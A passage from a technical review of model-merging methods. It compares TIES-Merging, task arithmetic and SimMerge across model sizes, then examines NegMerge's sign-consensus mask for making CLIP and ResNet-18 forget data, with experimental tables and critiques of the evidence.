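| Pre-trained only, 8 billion | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Pre-trained only, 24 billion | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Pre-trained only, 64 billion | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

On the largest instruction-tuned model, the choice of rule made no difference. Yadav, Vu and colleagues suggest that such a model has far more weights than the fine-tuning data can determine, so careful handling of conflicts matters less. But the gap between TIES-Merging and plain averaging rises from 0.02 to 0.03 to 0.09 as models get larger, then falls to zero. On the largest model without instruction tuning, the two rules tied at 0.80 when two models were merged, and TIES-Merging fell behind as more were added.

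On the tasks the merged models were trained on, task arithmetic scored at least as well as TIES-Merging, after rounding to two decimals, in all 32 combinations of base model and number of merged models. The choice of base model affected scores far more than the choice of merging rule. For example, when merging eight models of 8 billion weights each, switching to the instruction-tuned base raised the TIES-Merging score from 0.29 to 0.88.

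On tasks that none of the merged models had trained on, the eight-model merges of the largest instruction-tuned model scored 1.09 to 1.10 times the base model's result. TIES-Merging scored highest, at 1.10, but its lead was too small to mean much. A single model trained on all eight kinds of task scored 1.05 times the base model's result.

Two years later, *SimMerge* tested sign election on Cohere's 7-billion-weight models. Each merge combined two specialists from different areas (code, mathematics, other languages, or answering with retrieved documents). Across 240 pairs, a straight average gave the best result 96 times, a curved path between the two models (SLERP) 88 times, and TIES-Merging 56 times. On mathematics, TIES-Merging closed 83% of the gap between the outside model and the specialist, but on multilingual tasks the merged model did worse than the outside model alone.

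SimMerge handles this variation by choosing a rule for each pair. A small network predicts how well each rule will work from measurements that take little compute, such as how much the two models' outputs differ on a few unlabeled examples and how far apart their weights are. Its choices closed 65.0% of the gap on average, while the best fixed rule, straight averaging, closed 41.8%. This is good evidence that no single rule suits every pair, and that measurements taken before merging can predict which rule will work.

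SimMerge merges three or four models by adding them one at a time, so each TIES-Merging vote still covers only two models. At B, keeping the larger change in each conflict ends at −0.9 in any order, while a joint vote among the three gives +0.5. In three-model merges with 111 billion weights, TIES-Merging lost 13.9% of the specialist's score, averaging lost 14.5% and SLERP lost 12.4%, while the merges SimMerge chose lost 7.8%.

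TIES-Merging can also do worse than plain averaging when many models are merged. *EMR-Merging* combined thirty image models, each fine-tuned on its own data set. The separate models averaged 93.0%, while the merged models scored 48.9% with task arithmetic, 42.5% with plain averaging and 37.5% with TIES-Merging. Yadav and colleagues had found in 2023 that the advantage of TIES-Merging over averaging grew as they went from two models to seven, but that trend evidently doesn't continue.

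Trimming may explain some of this. If the largest fifth of each model's changes fell on weights independently of the other models, seven models would together change 79% of all weights, and thirty would change 99.9%. The disjoint mean then applies most of these changes at full strength, including changes that only one task needs. Real updates overlap more, but the effect is in the same direction. On eight fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a small language model, *EMR-Merging* found TIES-Merging ahead of task arithmetic on five tasks and behind on three.

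### Do sign conflicts cause the loss?

TIES-Merging is based on the idea that merged models perform badly partly because their updates cancel. Wang and colleagues tested this by making cancellation impossible. They divided CLIP's weights at random into eight equal parts and trained a different part on each image task, keeping the rest frozen. At most one task changed each weight, so summing the updates preserved every change exactly.

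The merged model still scored only 68.8%, against an average of 89.8% for the separate models, a loss of 21.0 points. With ordinary fine-tuning, where updates overlap and conflict, the loss was 21.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tasks interfere with each other even when their weights don't overlap. Changing a weight to help the model read satellite photographs also alters the internal signals it uses to recognize cars, even if training on cars never changed that weight.

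This is the strongest evidence against the premise. It shows that a merge can lose this much without any conflict, but it doesn't rule out that conflicts do harm when they occur. Training only a random eighth of the weights is also an unusual kind of fine-tuning, and it made the separate models 3 points worse.

The masks in *EMR-Merging* seem to support the opposite conclusion, since switching off each change that opposed a task's own sign raised accuracy from 59.3% to 86.8%, the largest gain from any step. But the mask does more than settle conflicts. Where a task barely changed a weight, the sign of its change is close to random, so the mask also switches off about half of the other tasks' changes there. Wang and colleagues got a similar recovery with masks that select weights by how close the task's change is to the summed change, instead of by sign. Applying each task's own mask to the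 sum of eight CLIP updates gave 92.6% accuracy, against 92.8% for the separate models.

Both results fit the view that a task suffers mainly because the other tasks' changes are present at all. But they may overstate how much the merged weights preserved, because a mask with one bit per weight itself contains much information about what the model learned in fine-tuning.

The best evidence for the premise is still the 2023 experiment in which the correct signs, taken from a jointly trained model, closed most of the gap to joint training. That test used a single merged model with no masks, so the objection about switching tasks off doesn't apply. But it used a method that trains very few parameters, and fully fine-tuned models have given less support. Lee and colleagues saw fewer failed merges where signs disagreed more. In the PaLM-2 tests, a scaled sum that ignored conflicts was never worse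 than TIES-Merging on the tasks the merged models had trained on, though TIES-Merging was slightly ahead in some tests on new tasks.

Sign conflicts therefore probably cause some of the loss, and a larger share when few parameters are merged and each has a large effect. In fully fine-tuned models, most of the loss seems to come from interference that comparing single weights can't detect, because the internal signals depend on many weights at once. Subspace methods, which *SimMerge* mentions but doesn't test, try to address this by comparing directions that span many weights.

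TIES-Merging remains a standard option in merging software and a common baseline in research. It outperforms a plain sum on small image models with roughly eight to twenty tasks. For language models, a developer who can tune λ should try a scaled sum first, and on a large instruction-tuned base a plain average may do just as well. TIES-Merging is also worth testing when evaluation takes little compute, since it was the best of three rules in nearly a quarter of SimMerge's pairs.

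## Keeping only the changes on which every model agrees

TIES-Merging combines models that have learned different tasks, so when they disagree on the sign of a parameter's change, it chooses one sign. In unlearning by negation, all the fine-tuned models can train on the same forget set, the data whose influence a developer wants to remove. NegMerge (Kim et al.) therefore subtracts only the changes that have the same sign in every model.

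### Building the mask

Negation is sensitive to the fine-tuning settings, so developers usually fine-tune many copies on the forget set and keep only the one whose update works best. Kim and colleagues use all of them, typically 10 to 30 models. For CLIP, they fine-tuned 30 copies on each data set and varied only the random alterations of the training images, applying one to three per image at ten strengths. For a small image classifier, they made 27 models by varying the length of training, the weight decay (which pulls the weights toward zero) and the label smoothing (which makes the target answers slightly less certain).

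The program then compares the n updates at each weight. Where all of them have the same sign it averages them, and everywhere else it sets the change to zero:

τ_merged = (1/n) Σ_k (τ_k ⊙ 1_sign-consistent)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector 1_sign-consistent is the sign-consensus mask, which is 1 at each weight where all n signs match and 0 elsewhere. The last step is ordinary negation of τ_merged.

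Here are the six example weights again, with the results of three merging rules.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do all three signs match? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Plain average | +0.70 | +0.03 | −0.27 | +0.13 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| TIES-Merging | +0.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Sign-consensus mask | +0.70 | 0 | −0.27 | +0.13 | 0 | +0.20 |

At a weight that passes the mask, all n changes enter the average, so the result is the plain average. The masked and plain averages differ only at B and E, where the plain average is already small, so the norm of the merged update stays practically the same. But a real model has millions of contested weights, and the small changes that plain averaging leaves at them add up.

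TIES-Merging treats four of the weights the opposite way, resolving the sign conflicts at B and E and trimming D and F. The mask has no trimming step, so it keeps D even though no model moved that weight by more than 0.2.

Because the mask ignores size, a tiny change in one model can make it drop a weight that the others changed much more. If Model 2 had raised C by 0.01 instead of lowering it by 0.1, the mask would drop C, although the other two models lowered it by 0.5 and 0.2. TIES-Merging would still return −0.5. A single badly trained model with random signs would make the mask drop about half of the weights on which the others agree. Kim and colleagues noticed that models trained with unreasonable settings add noise, and they advise keeping such models out of the pool.

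Keeping only unanimous changes suits models that learned from the same data. *CATA* (Lin, Dong et al., 2026) handles requests to forget that arrive one after another, each with its own forget set. It fine-tunes the original model on each set, reverses and trims the update, and combines all the updates so far with the magnitude vote of TIES-Merging. A consensus mask would be a poor choice there because it would discard the changes specific to one request, which are the ones needed to fulfill it.

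### The AND-mask

The rule has a close precedent in a method for training models, though Kim and colleagues do not cite it and name model soups and other merging work as their inspiration. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem it addresses with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner marked the solutions with arrows in one book and wrote them out by hand in the other. A student could solve every puzzle by following the arrows and notes or by learning to play chess, but only learning chess would help with a third book.

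Ordinary training averages the gradients from all the examples. Parascandolo and colleagues compare this to a logical OR, since a pattern that helps with one part of the data enters the model even if it is useless elsewhere. They wanted a logical AND, which admits only what helps everywhere. Their data come from d "environments", such as the two books, and at each training step the program computes one gradient per environment. It keeps the averaged gradient at weight j only if

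|Σ_e sign(g_e,j)| ≥ T·d

where g_e,j is the gradient from environment e at that weight and T is a threshold from 0 to 1. With T = 1 all the signs must match, and with T = 0 the rule is plain averaging. An average multiplied by a mask of matching signs is also what NegMerge computes.

The mask's form comes from the geometric mean, which multiplies its inputs and so is small when any of them is small. The geometric mean has no natural meaning for numbers of mixed sign, so Parascandolo and colleagues set components with mixed signs to zero. They use the ordinary average for the rest, because common optimizers rescale each component anyway.

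"Learning explanations that are hard to vary" tested the mask on an artificial classification task. Two inputs placed each example on one of two interleaved spirals, a pattern that held in every environment but was hard to learn. The other 32 contained an easy shortcut that differed between environments. Networks with standard safeguards against overfitting learned the shortcuts and did no better than chance on test data where the shortcuts were random. The AND-mask was the only method to reach perfect test accuracy, and it worked best with T = 1.

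In another test, Parascandolo and colleagues gave photographs random labels and treated every photograph as its own environment. The model memorized the labels under ordinary training, but even a slightly raised agreement threshold prevented this. With the true labels, both methods learned the task.

The AND-mask and NegMerge both vary something that should not matter and keep what stays the same. The AND-mask compares data from different sources, so a pattern peculiar to one source causes disagreement. NegMerge uses the same data throughout and varies the training settings. Kim and colleagues conjecture that changes with a consistent sign come from the forget set, which all the models share, and that inconsistent ones come from the settings. A shortcut peculiar to the forget set would pass the NegMerge mask, which is desirable when the aim is to remove everything the models learned from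 that set.

Tenison, Sreeramadas and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning*, had already compared the signs of weight updates rather than single gradients. In federated learning, many devices train copies of one model on their own private data, and a server averages the resulting updates. In their method, the server compares the signs of these updates, each produced by many training steps. The arithmetic is close to NegMerge's, but the devices hold different data and the server repeats the merge after every round.

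### How many weights would agree by chance

Some signs will match even if fine-tuning moves weights at random. If each of n models independently raises or lowers a weight with equal probability, the chance that they all raise it or all lower it is 2 × (1/2)^n = 2^(1−n). That is 6.25% for 5 models and about 0.2% for 10.

Kim and colleagues report how many entries of the merged update are zero for different numbers of models. These counts include weights that no model could change, because the researchers froze CLIP's attention layers, among others, during fine-tuning. Even a single model's update is about 47.5% zeros. The table for the Cars data set therefore also gives the share of changed weights that survive.

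| Models | Survivors, share of all weights | Survivors, share of changed weights | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.9% | 44% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 12.5% | 24% | 0.006% |
| 20 | 11.2% | 21% | 0.0002% |
| 30 | 9.7% | 18% | 0.0000002% |

Models agree on the sign of a change far more often than they would if each sign were an independent coin flip. With 30 models, chance would leave about two changed weights in a billion, but nearly one in five survives. Of the eight data sets, Cars had the highest share of surviving weights, while GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, kept about 10%.

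Many weights probably lean in one direction, some more reliably than others. If the weights were instead split between a fixed group with certain signs and a remainder that moved at random, about 40% of all weights would have certain signs, and the rest of the 44% that survive 5 models would have agreed by chance. About 40% would then survive 10 models, but only 29% do. A weight that rises in 95% of runs survives 5 models 77% of the time but 30 models only 21% of the time.

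The comparison with chance shows that something the models share pushes their weights in the same direction. It doesn't show that the forget set is the cause, because the models also share a base and most of their training settings.

In the same CLIP model, agreement also increased with depth. The mask zeroed an average of 73% of the entries in the four shallowest layers and 63% in the four deepest. Both averages are well below the 90.3% for the whole model, perhaps because they weight short vectors and large matrices equally, so only the trend is informative. Kim and colleagues' untested explanation is that fine-tuning easily disturbs the general knowledge in shallow layers, while deep layers contain task-specific knowledge.

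### Merging without storing every model

Computing the mask doesn't require storing all thirty large models at once, because Kim and colleagues update it each time a new model finishes training. A simple way to do this is to keep a running total of the changes at each weight. When a new change has the opposite sign to the total, the program sets the total to zero and ignores that weight from then on. At B, the total is +0.6 after Model 1, Model 2's −0.9 resets it to zero, and Model 3's +0.4 has no effect. After the last model, the program divides the totals by n.

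TIES-Merging can't use this exact mechanism, because the last model may change the winning sign. Kim and colleagues say it can't use such a mechanism at all, but if the developer fixes k in advance, four running vectors are enough: the total and the count of the positive trimmed changes at each weight, and the same for the negative ones. The mask needs less storage than these vectors, but only by a fixed factor.

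The larger saving is in the search for λ, because trying 20 values on each of 30 models takes 600 evaluations, while trying them on one merged update takes 20. Merging the 30 Cars models took 37 seconds, compared with 12 for a plain average and 128 for TIES-Merging. The developer still has to fine-tune all 30 models, which is extra work unless they would have trained them anyway.

### Less than full agreement

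Kim and colleagues mention in a footnote that the mask could accept partial consensus, but they use a simpler rule and leave this option untested. It is worth testing because signs vary in reliability, so full agreement becomes harder to reach with every model added. With 30 models, requiring full agreement would keep 21% of the weights that rise in 95% of runs, while requiring at least 27 to agree would keep 94%. By the formula that Parascandolo and colleagues give for partial agreement, only about 0.0008% of weights would pass the looser rule by chance. A single badly trained model could also no longer exclude a change on its own.

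A rule that doesn't require unanimity must specify how to treat the models that disagree. If 27 models raise a weight and 3 lower it, the program can average all 30 changes or only the 27. If it averages only the majority's changes and the threshold is a bare majority, the rule becomes a TIES-style vote with one vote per model and no trimming. Raising the threshold to unanimity gives the consensus mask.

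In work on gradients, Tenison and colleagues found that a hard mask slowed training, so they shrink contested changes instead of deleting them. Each weight's agreement score is the absolute value of the average sign of its changes across devices, which is 1/3 when two of three devices agree. If the score is below a set threshold, the server multiplies the averaged change by it. The slowdown from a hard mask matters less for NegMerge, which merges only once.

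*SAND-mask* (2021) adds a magnitude test to the AND-mask and gives a gradient full weight only when the environments agree on its size as well as its direction. Applied to weight updates, such a test would separate A (changes of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7) from C (changes of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2). The sign-consensus mask treats A and C alike. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* uses a threshold of k models, but to combine different tasks, so its results don't show whether partial consensus would help a model forget.

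### Reading the signs of low-rank adapters

Developers often fine-tune large models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, B and A, alongside it. Their product BA is the weight update, so its signs are the ones to compare across models, even though comparing the signs of the factors would take less computation. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a common rank of 8, the two factors hold about 66,000 numbers, while the product has nearly 17 million.

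The signs of the entries in the factors B and A are partly arbitrary. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) points out that BA equals (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix R, so many pairs of factors describe the same update. For example, reversing every sign in both factors leaves the update unchanged, just as 2 × 0.3 and −2 × −0.3 both equal 0.6. If two models changed the weights identically but had factors with opposite signs, a mask applied to the factors would treat every entry as a disagreement.

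The problem can arise in practice, because LoRA usually initializes A randomly. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Adam optimizer preserves sign reversals of this kind during training. Two runs that differ only by such a reversal in their random starting values therefore end with factors that differ by the same reversal but produce the same update. *GPart* (2026) also warns that operations on the factors can depend on how an adapter represents its update, and singles out rules that work entry by entry, such as TIES-Merging.

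Evidence on how much this lowers performance is mixed, and it concerns other merging rules. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) found that merging the factors separately lowered performance by more than 10% on average, compared with merging the products. It attributes the drop to the extra terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which pair one model's factor with another's. *Mostly Reading* (2026) found a sign election over the factors slightly ahead of merging the updates in eight of nine comparisons, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. It did not compare this with a sign election over the products, which would settle the question.

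The safe way to apply a sign-consensus mask is to multiply out each BA, compare the signs of the products, and average the products. With a running total, only one full-size matrix per layer has to stay in memory. The result generally no longer factors into two thin matrices, because zeroing scattered entries destroys the low-rank structure, so the developer has to subtract it from the full weights or approximate it with a new adapter.

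### The theoretical argument

Kim and colleagues write in their conclusion that NegMerge "currently lacks theoretical justification". The paper has an appendix titled "Theoretical Analysis", but it contains no theorem or proof. Kim and colleagues claim there that unanimity makes the merged update more robust by leaving fewer nonzero entries, and that a stable merged model exists, which the result approaches as more updates are added. In support, they cite the robustness of averaged models and argue that a sparser update keeps the model near its original weights, where the loss tends to be low.

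Staying near the original weights may explain why the model keeps its other abilities, but not why it forgets. A mask that deleted every change would leave the model at its starting point, and it would forget nothing. Sparsity also didn't reliably predict forgetting in the experiments. A plain average leaves almost every changed weight nonzero, just as MagMax does, yet it forgot more than MagMax in the CLIP tests.

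A sparse update also doesn't guarantee a small step, because the developer can raise λ to compensate. Kim and colleagues scale every method's update until CLIP loses about 5% of its accuracy on general images.

The low-loss argument also has a gap for negation, because the studies cited for it examine the straight line between two trained networks. Negation starts at the original model and moves away from the fine-tuned ones, so the result lies outside that line, and the studies don't show that its loss is low.

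Unless some weights have perfectly reliable signs, adding models eventually empties the mask, so the claim that more models are always better cannot hold indefinitely. Forgetting generally improved as the number of models rose from 5 to 30, but on Cars it was strongest with 15.

Parascandolo and colleagues give a sounder argument for the mask by analyzing gradients of pure random noise. Averaging d such gradients shrinks the expected squared size of the step in proportion to 1/d, while the AND-mask shrinks it exponentially in d. The same calculation applies to weight updates. If ten models' changes at a weight are independent noise, their plain average retains 10% of the mean square of a single change, and the masked average retains about 0.1%. The mask therefore filters out random variation between runs very well. However, the proof covers only the noise and doesn't establish that the consistent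 changes that remain belong to the forget set, or that subtracting them leaves everything else intact.

NegMerge's mask compares only models trained on the forget set, so it can't identify weights that the model also needs for other tasks. If all 30 models raise such a weight, it passes the mask, and the choice of λ is the only protection. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) also uses the data to preserve. It treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem and derives an AND rule from the conditions for a solution. The rule combines a gradient for the data to forget with one for the data to preserve, and changes a weight only where both permit the same direction.

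## Making image classifiers forget with the sign-consensus mask

There is no proof that unanimous changes belong to the forget set, so the case for NegMerge depends on experiments. Kim and colleagues tested two kinds of forgetting. The first aimed to make CLIP unable to classify a whole data set, such as photographs of cars. The second aimed to make a small classifier behave as though it had been trained without a random tenth of its training images.

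### Removing a data set from CLIP

CLIP had to forget eight data sets, one at a time. They contain cars, textures (DTD), satellite images (EuroSAT), aerial photographs (RESISC45), traffic signs (GTSRB), handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and scenes (SUN397). ImageNet served as the retain set. For each data set, every method used the same 30 fine-tuned copies of CLIP. The "best single model" in the table below is the copy whose update works best for forgetting.

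Any update can erase an ability if λ is large enough, so a fair comparison must set a limit on acceptable damage. Kim and colleagues required the model to keep at least 95% of CLIP's original ImageNet accuracy on validation images. On test images, the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP starts at 63.3%, which puts the floor near 60.2%, and every method finished between 60.4% and 61.1%. The methods can then be compared by their accuracy on the forget set, where lower is better.

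The table gives that accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight data sets. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are about the same size, but ViT-B/16 splits images into smaller patches. ViT-L/14 is much larger.

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before forgetting | 48.13 | 55.49 | 65.19 |
| Best single model | 23.63 | 20.64 | 19.17 |
| Plain average | 22.50 | 21.51 | 18.10 |
| Greedy soup | 23.31 | 21.34 | 17.71 |
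| MagMax | 25.24 | 24.45 | 21.71 |
| TIES-Merging | 26.21 | 23.78 | 22.70 |
| Sign-consensus mask | 20.76 | 19.24 | 17.32 |

The mask produced the most forgetting on all three models, but its lead over the next-best method shrank from 1.7 points on ViT-B/32 to 1.4 on ViT-B/16 and 0.4 on ViT-L/14. These are modest gains for 30 rounds of fine-tuning. In the original negation experiments, Ilharco and colleagues subtracted one update per data set, which lowered accuracy on the data to be forgotten to 24.0%, 21.3% and 19.0% on the same three models and kept slightly more ImageNet accuracy. The mask improved on their ViT-L/14 result by 1.7 points, while the best single model from the pool of 30 did not improve on it.

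On the large model, ViT-L/14, the methods are hard to tell apart on half of the data sets. EuroSAT, MNIST and SVHN have ten classes each, so guessing gives about 10% accuracy, and every method ended at 11% or below on all three. On traffic signs, every method ended between 3% and 4%. Any real difference between the methods has to come from cars, textures, aerial photographs and scenes.

On ViT-L/14, the mask beat plain averaging on only three of the eight data sets, by 6.9 points on scenes, 5.1 on aerial photographs and 0.3 on traffic signs. It lost by a point or less on four others. On Cars it lost by 3.6 points, leaving 32.7% accuracy, compared with 29.1% for plain averaging and 28.2% for the greedy soup. Its whole lead in the average therefore comes from scenes and aerial photographs. On each of the two smaller models, the mask had beaten plain averaging on Cars by about 4 points, and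 Kim and colleagues don't explain the reversal.

Forgetting was also far from complete on the harder data sets. With the mask, ViT-B/32's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 47.2% on scenes, from 59.6% to 27.4% on cars, and from 43.9% to 27.2% on textures.

The fine-tuning method made a much larger difference than the merging rule. In a second round of tests, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a linear approximation of the network, a technique from Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. There, the effect of a weight update is proportional to the update, so subtracting it does exactly the opposite of adding it. On ViT-B/32, the best single model left 8.88% accuracy, down from 23.63% under ordinary fine-tuning, and the mask lowered this to 8.03%. On ViT-B/16, the best single model left 6.92% and the mask 6.60%, and plain averaging again forgot cars better than the mask (5.0% against 6.6%). A developer who wants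 strong forgetting should switch to linear fine-tuning before trying to merge 30 models.

### Why rules for combining tasks forget less

On ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, both TIES-Merging and MagMax forgot less than the best single model did. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how few weights these rules set to zero. After a TIES merge of the 30 Cars models, 51.6% of the entries were zero, barely more than the 47.6% that stay frozen in fine-tuning. At least one model's change therefore survived trimming at about 92% of the weights that could change.

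How the rule treats a change that survives in only one model matters more than the number of zeros. If trimming removes a weight's change in 29 of the 30 models, the disjoint mean still applies the remaining model's change in full. This suits models that have learned different tasks, but here all 30 learned the same data, so a lone change more likely reflects the particular image alterations in one run. Subtracting it lowers ImageNet accuracy and removes little knowledge of cars, which probably leads to a smaller λ and weaker forgetting.

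MagMax has the same weakness in a stronger form, since it applies the most extreme of the 30 changes at every weight. Kim and colleagues' results from another test on ViT-B/32 support this reading. They kept the sign-consensus mask but replaced the average with the largest or the smallest of the 30 changes. Forget-set accuracy, averaged over the eight data sets, was 20.8% with the average, 21.7% with the smallest change and 23.0% with the largest. The mask with the largest change did slightly worse than a plain average with no mask (22.5%), so averaging matters about as much as masking.

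### Subtracting only agreeing or only conflicting weights

To test their conjecture that changes with a consistent sign come from the forget set, Kim and colleagues merged the 30 models for ViT-B/32 in three ways. "All" is the plain average, "agreeing" is NegMerge, and "conflicting" reverses the mask, keeping the average only at weights where the models' changes differ in sign. The table gives forget-set accuracy in percent at similar ImageNet accuracy.

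| Weights subtracted | Cars | Textures | Scenes | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 43.9 | 63.3 | 48.1 |
| All | 31.7 | 29.6 | 51.4 | 22.5 |
| Only conflicting | 40.2 | 31.9 | 58.3 | 27.0 |
| Only agreeing | 27.4 | 27.2 | 47.2 | 20.8 |

Subtracting the agreeing weights worked best on seven data sets and tied with "all" on the digits. For Cars, only about a tenth of CLIP's weights pass the mask, while more than four-tenths are in conflict, so subtracting the agreeing weights made the model forget more with far fewer changes than subtracting the conflicting ones. This is good evidence that sign agreement is informative.

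Subtracting the conflicting weights alone still lowered the average accuracy from 48.1% to 27.0%, about three-quarters of the drop from subtracting the agreeing weights and nearly as good as TIES-Merging. This is partly because the test treats a weight that 29 models raised and one lowered the same as a weight that 15 raised and 15 lowered. In the first case, the average is still a large change in a consistent direction and probably carries much of what the models learned.

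The experiment also lacks a control that would show how much the choice of weights matters. Any mask that leaves nine-tenths of the model untouched might reduce the damage to ImageNet accuracy, and Kim and colleagues didn't try a random mask of the same size or one that keeps the largest average changes. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) describes such a control for SalUn, a method that trains the model on random labels for the forget set but updates only the weights with the largest gradients there. The control updates an equal number of random weights instead and changes nothing else. The paper concludes that the choice of weights does not explain how a class disappears from the model's internal representations. NegMerge chooses its weights differently and may well pass such a test, but the comparison with conflicting weights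 alone can't show whether it would.

The best evidence for the mask comes from adding the update to CLIP instead of subtracting it. If contested changes are mostly side effects, leaving them out should preserve ImageNet accuracy without much loss on the new task, and this is roughly what happened.

| Update added | Cars | ImageNet | Textures | ImageNet | Scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
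| None | 59.6 | 66.7 | 43.9 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Plain average | 87.2 | 55.3 | 79.0 | 52.8 | 76.0 | 57.1 |
| Agreeing weights only | 87.1 | 61.7 | 76.3 | 63.0 | 76.3 | 63.4 |

Including the contested weights lowered ImageNet accuracy by 6 to 10 points and didn't improve accuracy on cars or scenes, though it raised accuracy on textures by 2.7 points. But unlike the forgetting test, this test doesn't hold ImageNet accuracy equal across the methods. A plain average with a smaller λ would also disturb CLIP less, so some of the gap may exist only because the masked update is a smaller edit.

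Kim and colleagues also show heat maps of the regions that drive the model's answer in one photograph of a cloud and one of an airplane. The model responds less to the object after the agreeing weights are subtracted than after the conflicting ones are. These two examples illustrate the result but add little evidence for it.

### How many models, and which ones

Kim and colleagues merged between 5 and 30 of the ViT-B/32 models to see how much additional models help, and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives forget-set accuracy in percent.

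| Models merged | Cars | Textures | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.5 | 28.8 | 49.7 |
| 10 | 26.6 | 27.8 | 48.7 |
| 15 | 26.0 | 27.7 | 47.7 |
| 20 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 47.8 |
| 25 | 26.6 | 27.3 | 47.0 |
| 30 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 47.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 10 models. The average over all eight data sets is 22.6% with 5 models, 21.2% with 10, 20.7% with 20 and 20.8% with 30. With 5 models, the mask produces about as much forgetting as a plain average of all 30.

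On Cars, 30 models did worse than 15. Part of the difference comes from the choice of λ. The 15-model merge subtracted slightly more, ending at 60.0% on ImageNet against 60.4% for the 30-model merge. The results for 10 and 20 models also varied by 0.7 to 0.8 points between draws. The safest conclusion is that going from 15 to 30 models brought no gain on Cars, although the share of surviving weights kept falling.

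The mix of training settings matters more than the number of models. Kim and colleagues built seven pools of 6 to 64 models by varying the image alterations, learning rate, weight decay and label smoothing. The mask beat the best single model in every pool, by 1.0 to 2.9 points on average. Its best result, 19.08%, came from a pool of 8 models, and its worst, 22.65%, from the largest pool, which had 64. Even the best single model from the 8-model pool (21.19%) was within half a point of the mask over the original 30 (20.76%).

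These pool tests compare the mask only with the best single model. They show that merging several updates reliably beats picking one, but not whether plain averaging would have done just as well in the other six pools.

### Forgetting random images

The second problem is harder to judge. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, then tried to make it forget a random 10% of the training images, called the forget set. The target is a model retrained from scratch on the other 90%. This retrained model classifies 94.76% of the forget set correctly, because those images look much like the remaining images of the same class. Low accuracy on the forget set would therefore be a sign of damage.

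Kim and colleagues compare each unlearned model with the retrained one on four measures and average the differences to get a gap, which is 0 for a perfect match. Three measures are accuracy on the retain set, the forget set and new test images. The fourth is how hard it is to tell from the model which images it was trained on.

A membership-inference attack tries to tell whether an image was part of a model's training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on images they trained on. *Deep Unlearn* (2024) describes a common form of the attack, which computes the model's loss on images from two groups and trains a simple classifier to separate them. The score in this experiment is the share of the forget set that the attack classifies as images the model never saw, so forgetting raises it. The retrained model scores only 12.88%, because a good classifier is nearly as confident on new photographs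 as on old ones. An unlearned model should therefore score near 13%, and a much higher score would also count as a failure.

| Method | Retain | Forget | Test | Membership score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100.00 | 94.76 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 0 |
| Sign-consensus mask | 99.15 | 96.63 | 92.71 | 12.87 | 1.07 |
| SalUn, using all data | 99.62 | 97.15 | 93.93 | 14.39 | 1.15 |
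| Best single model | 98.36 | 94.85 | 91.49 | 10.91 | 1.62 |
| Plain average | 98.70 | 95.83 | 92.36 | 10.14 | 1.75 |
| TIES-Merging | 98.38 | 95.45 | 92.23 | 9.36 | 1.96 |
| MagMax | 98.38 | 97.97 | 91.53 | 8.45 | 3.00 |

Merging 27 models with the sign-consensus mask gave the smallest gap, without training on any of the retain set. SalUn's gap was 1.15 with the retain set and 2.20 with only the forget set. Not needing the retain set is an advantage for a developer who no longer has the other training data.

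The ranking depends heavily on the membership score. Over the three accuracies alone, the mask and the plain average tie with an average gap of 1.42, and SalUn is closer to the retrained model at 1.03. The mask leads both only because its membership score is within 0.01 of the retrained model's. That close a match is partly luck, since the score's standard deviation across the three runs was 1.29. A shift of that size would add about 0.3 to the mask's average gap, several times its lead over SalUn.

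Matching the retrained model's average score is also weak evidence that any individual image was forgotten. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes the basic attacks typical of unlearning papers as far from the state of the art. Stronger attacks such as U-LiRA train many extra models on different retain and forget sets, then judge each image separately. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024), U-LiRA nearly always beat a simpler attack on the same unlearned models. An attack like U-LiRA might still identify some of the images that NegMerge was supposed to remove.

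The mask had a slightly smaller gap than the best single model in all the other classifier tests. CUB is a set of bird photographs, Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small images, and VGG-16 and Swin-T are two other networks. The tests use ResNet-18 and a random 10% unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Test | Best single model, gap | Sign-consensus mask, gap |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Swin-T | 0.99 | 0.78 |
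| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1.64 | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10, pool of five models | 2.40 | 2.14 |
| CIFAR-10, one whole class | 4.18 | 3.73 |
| CIFAR-10, random 50% | 5.50 | 5.20 |
| CUB | 7.41 | 7.30 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.54 | 17.46 |

Kim and colleagues do not report the variation between runs for these tests, so readers cannot tell which leads exceed the noise. They included plain averaging only for CUB, where it scored 7.37.

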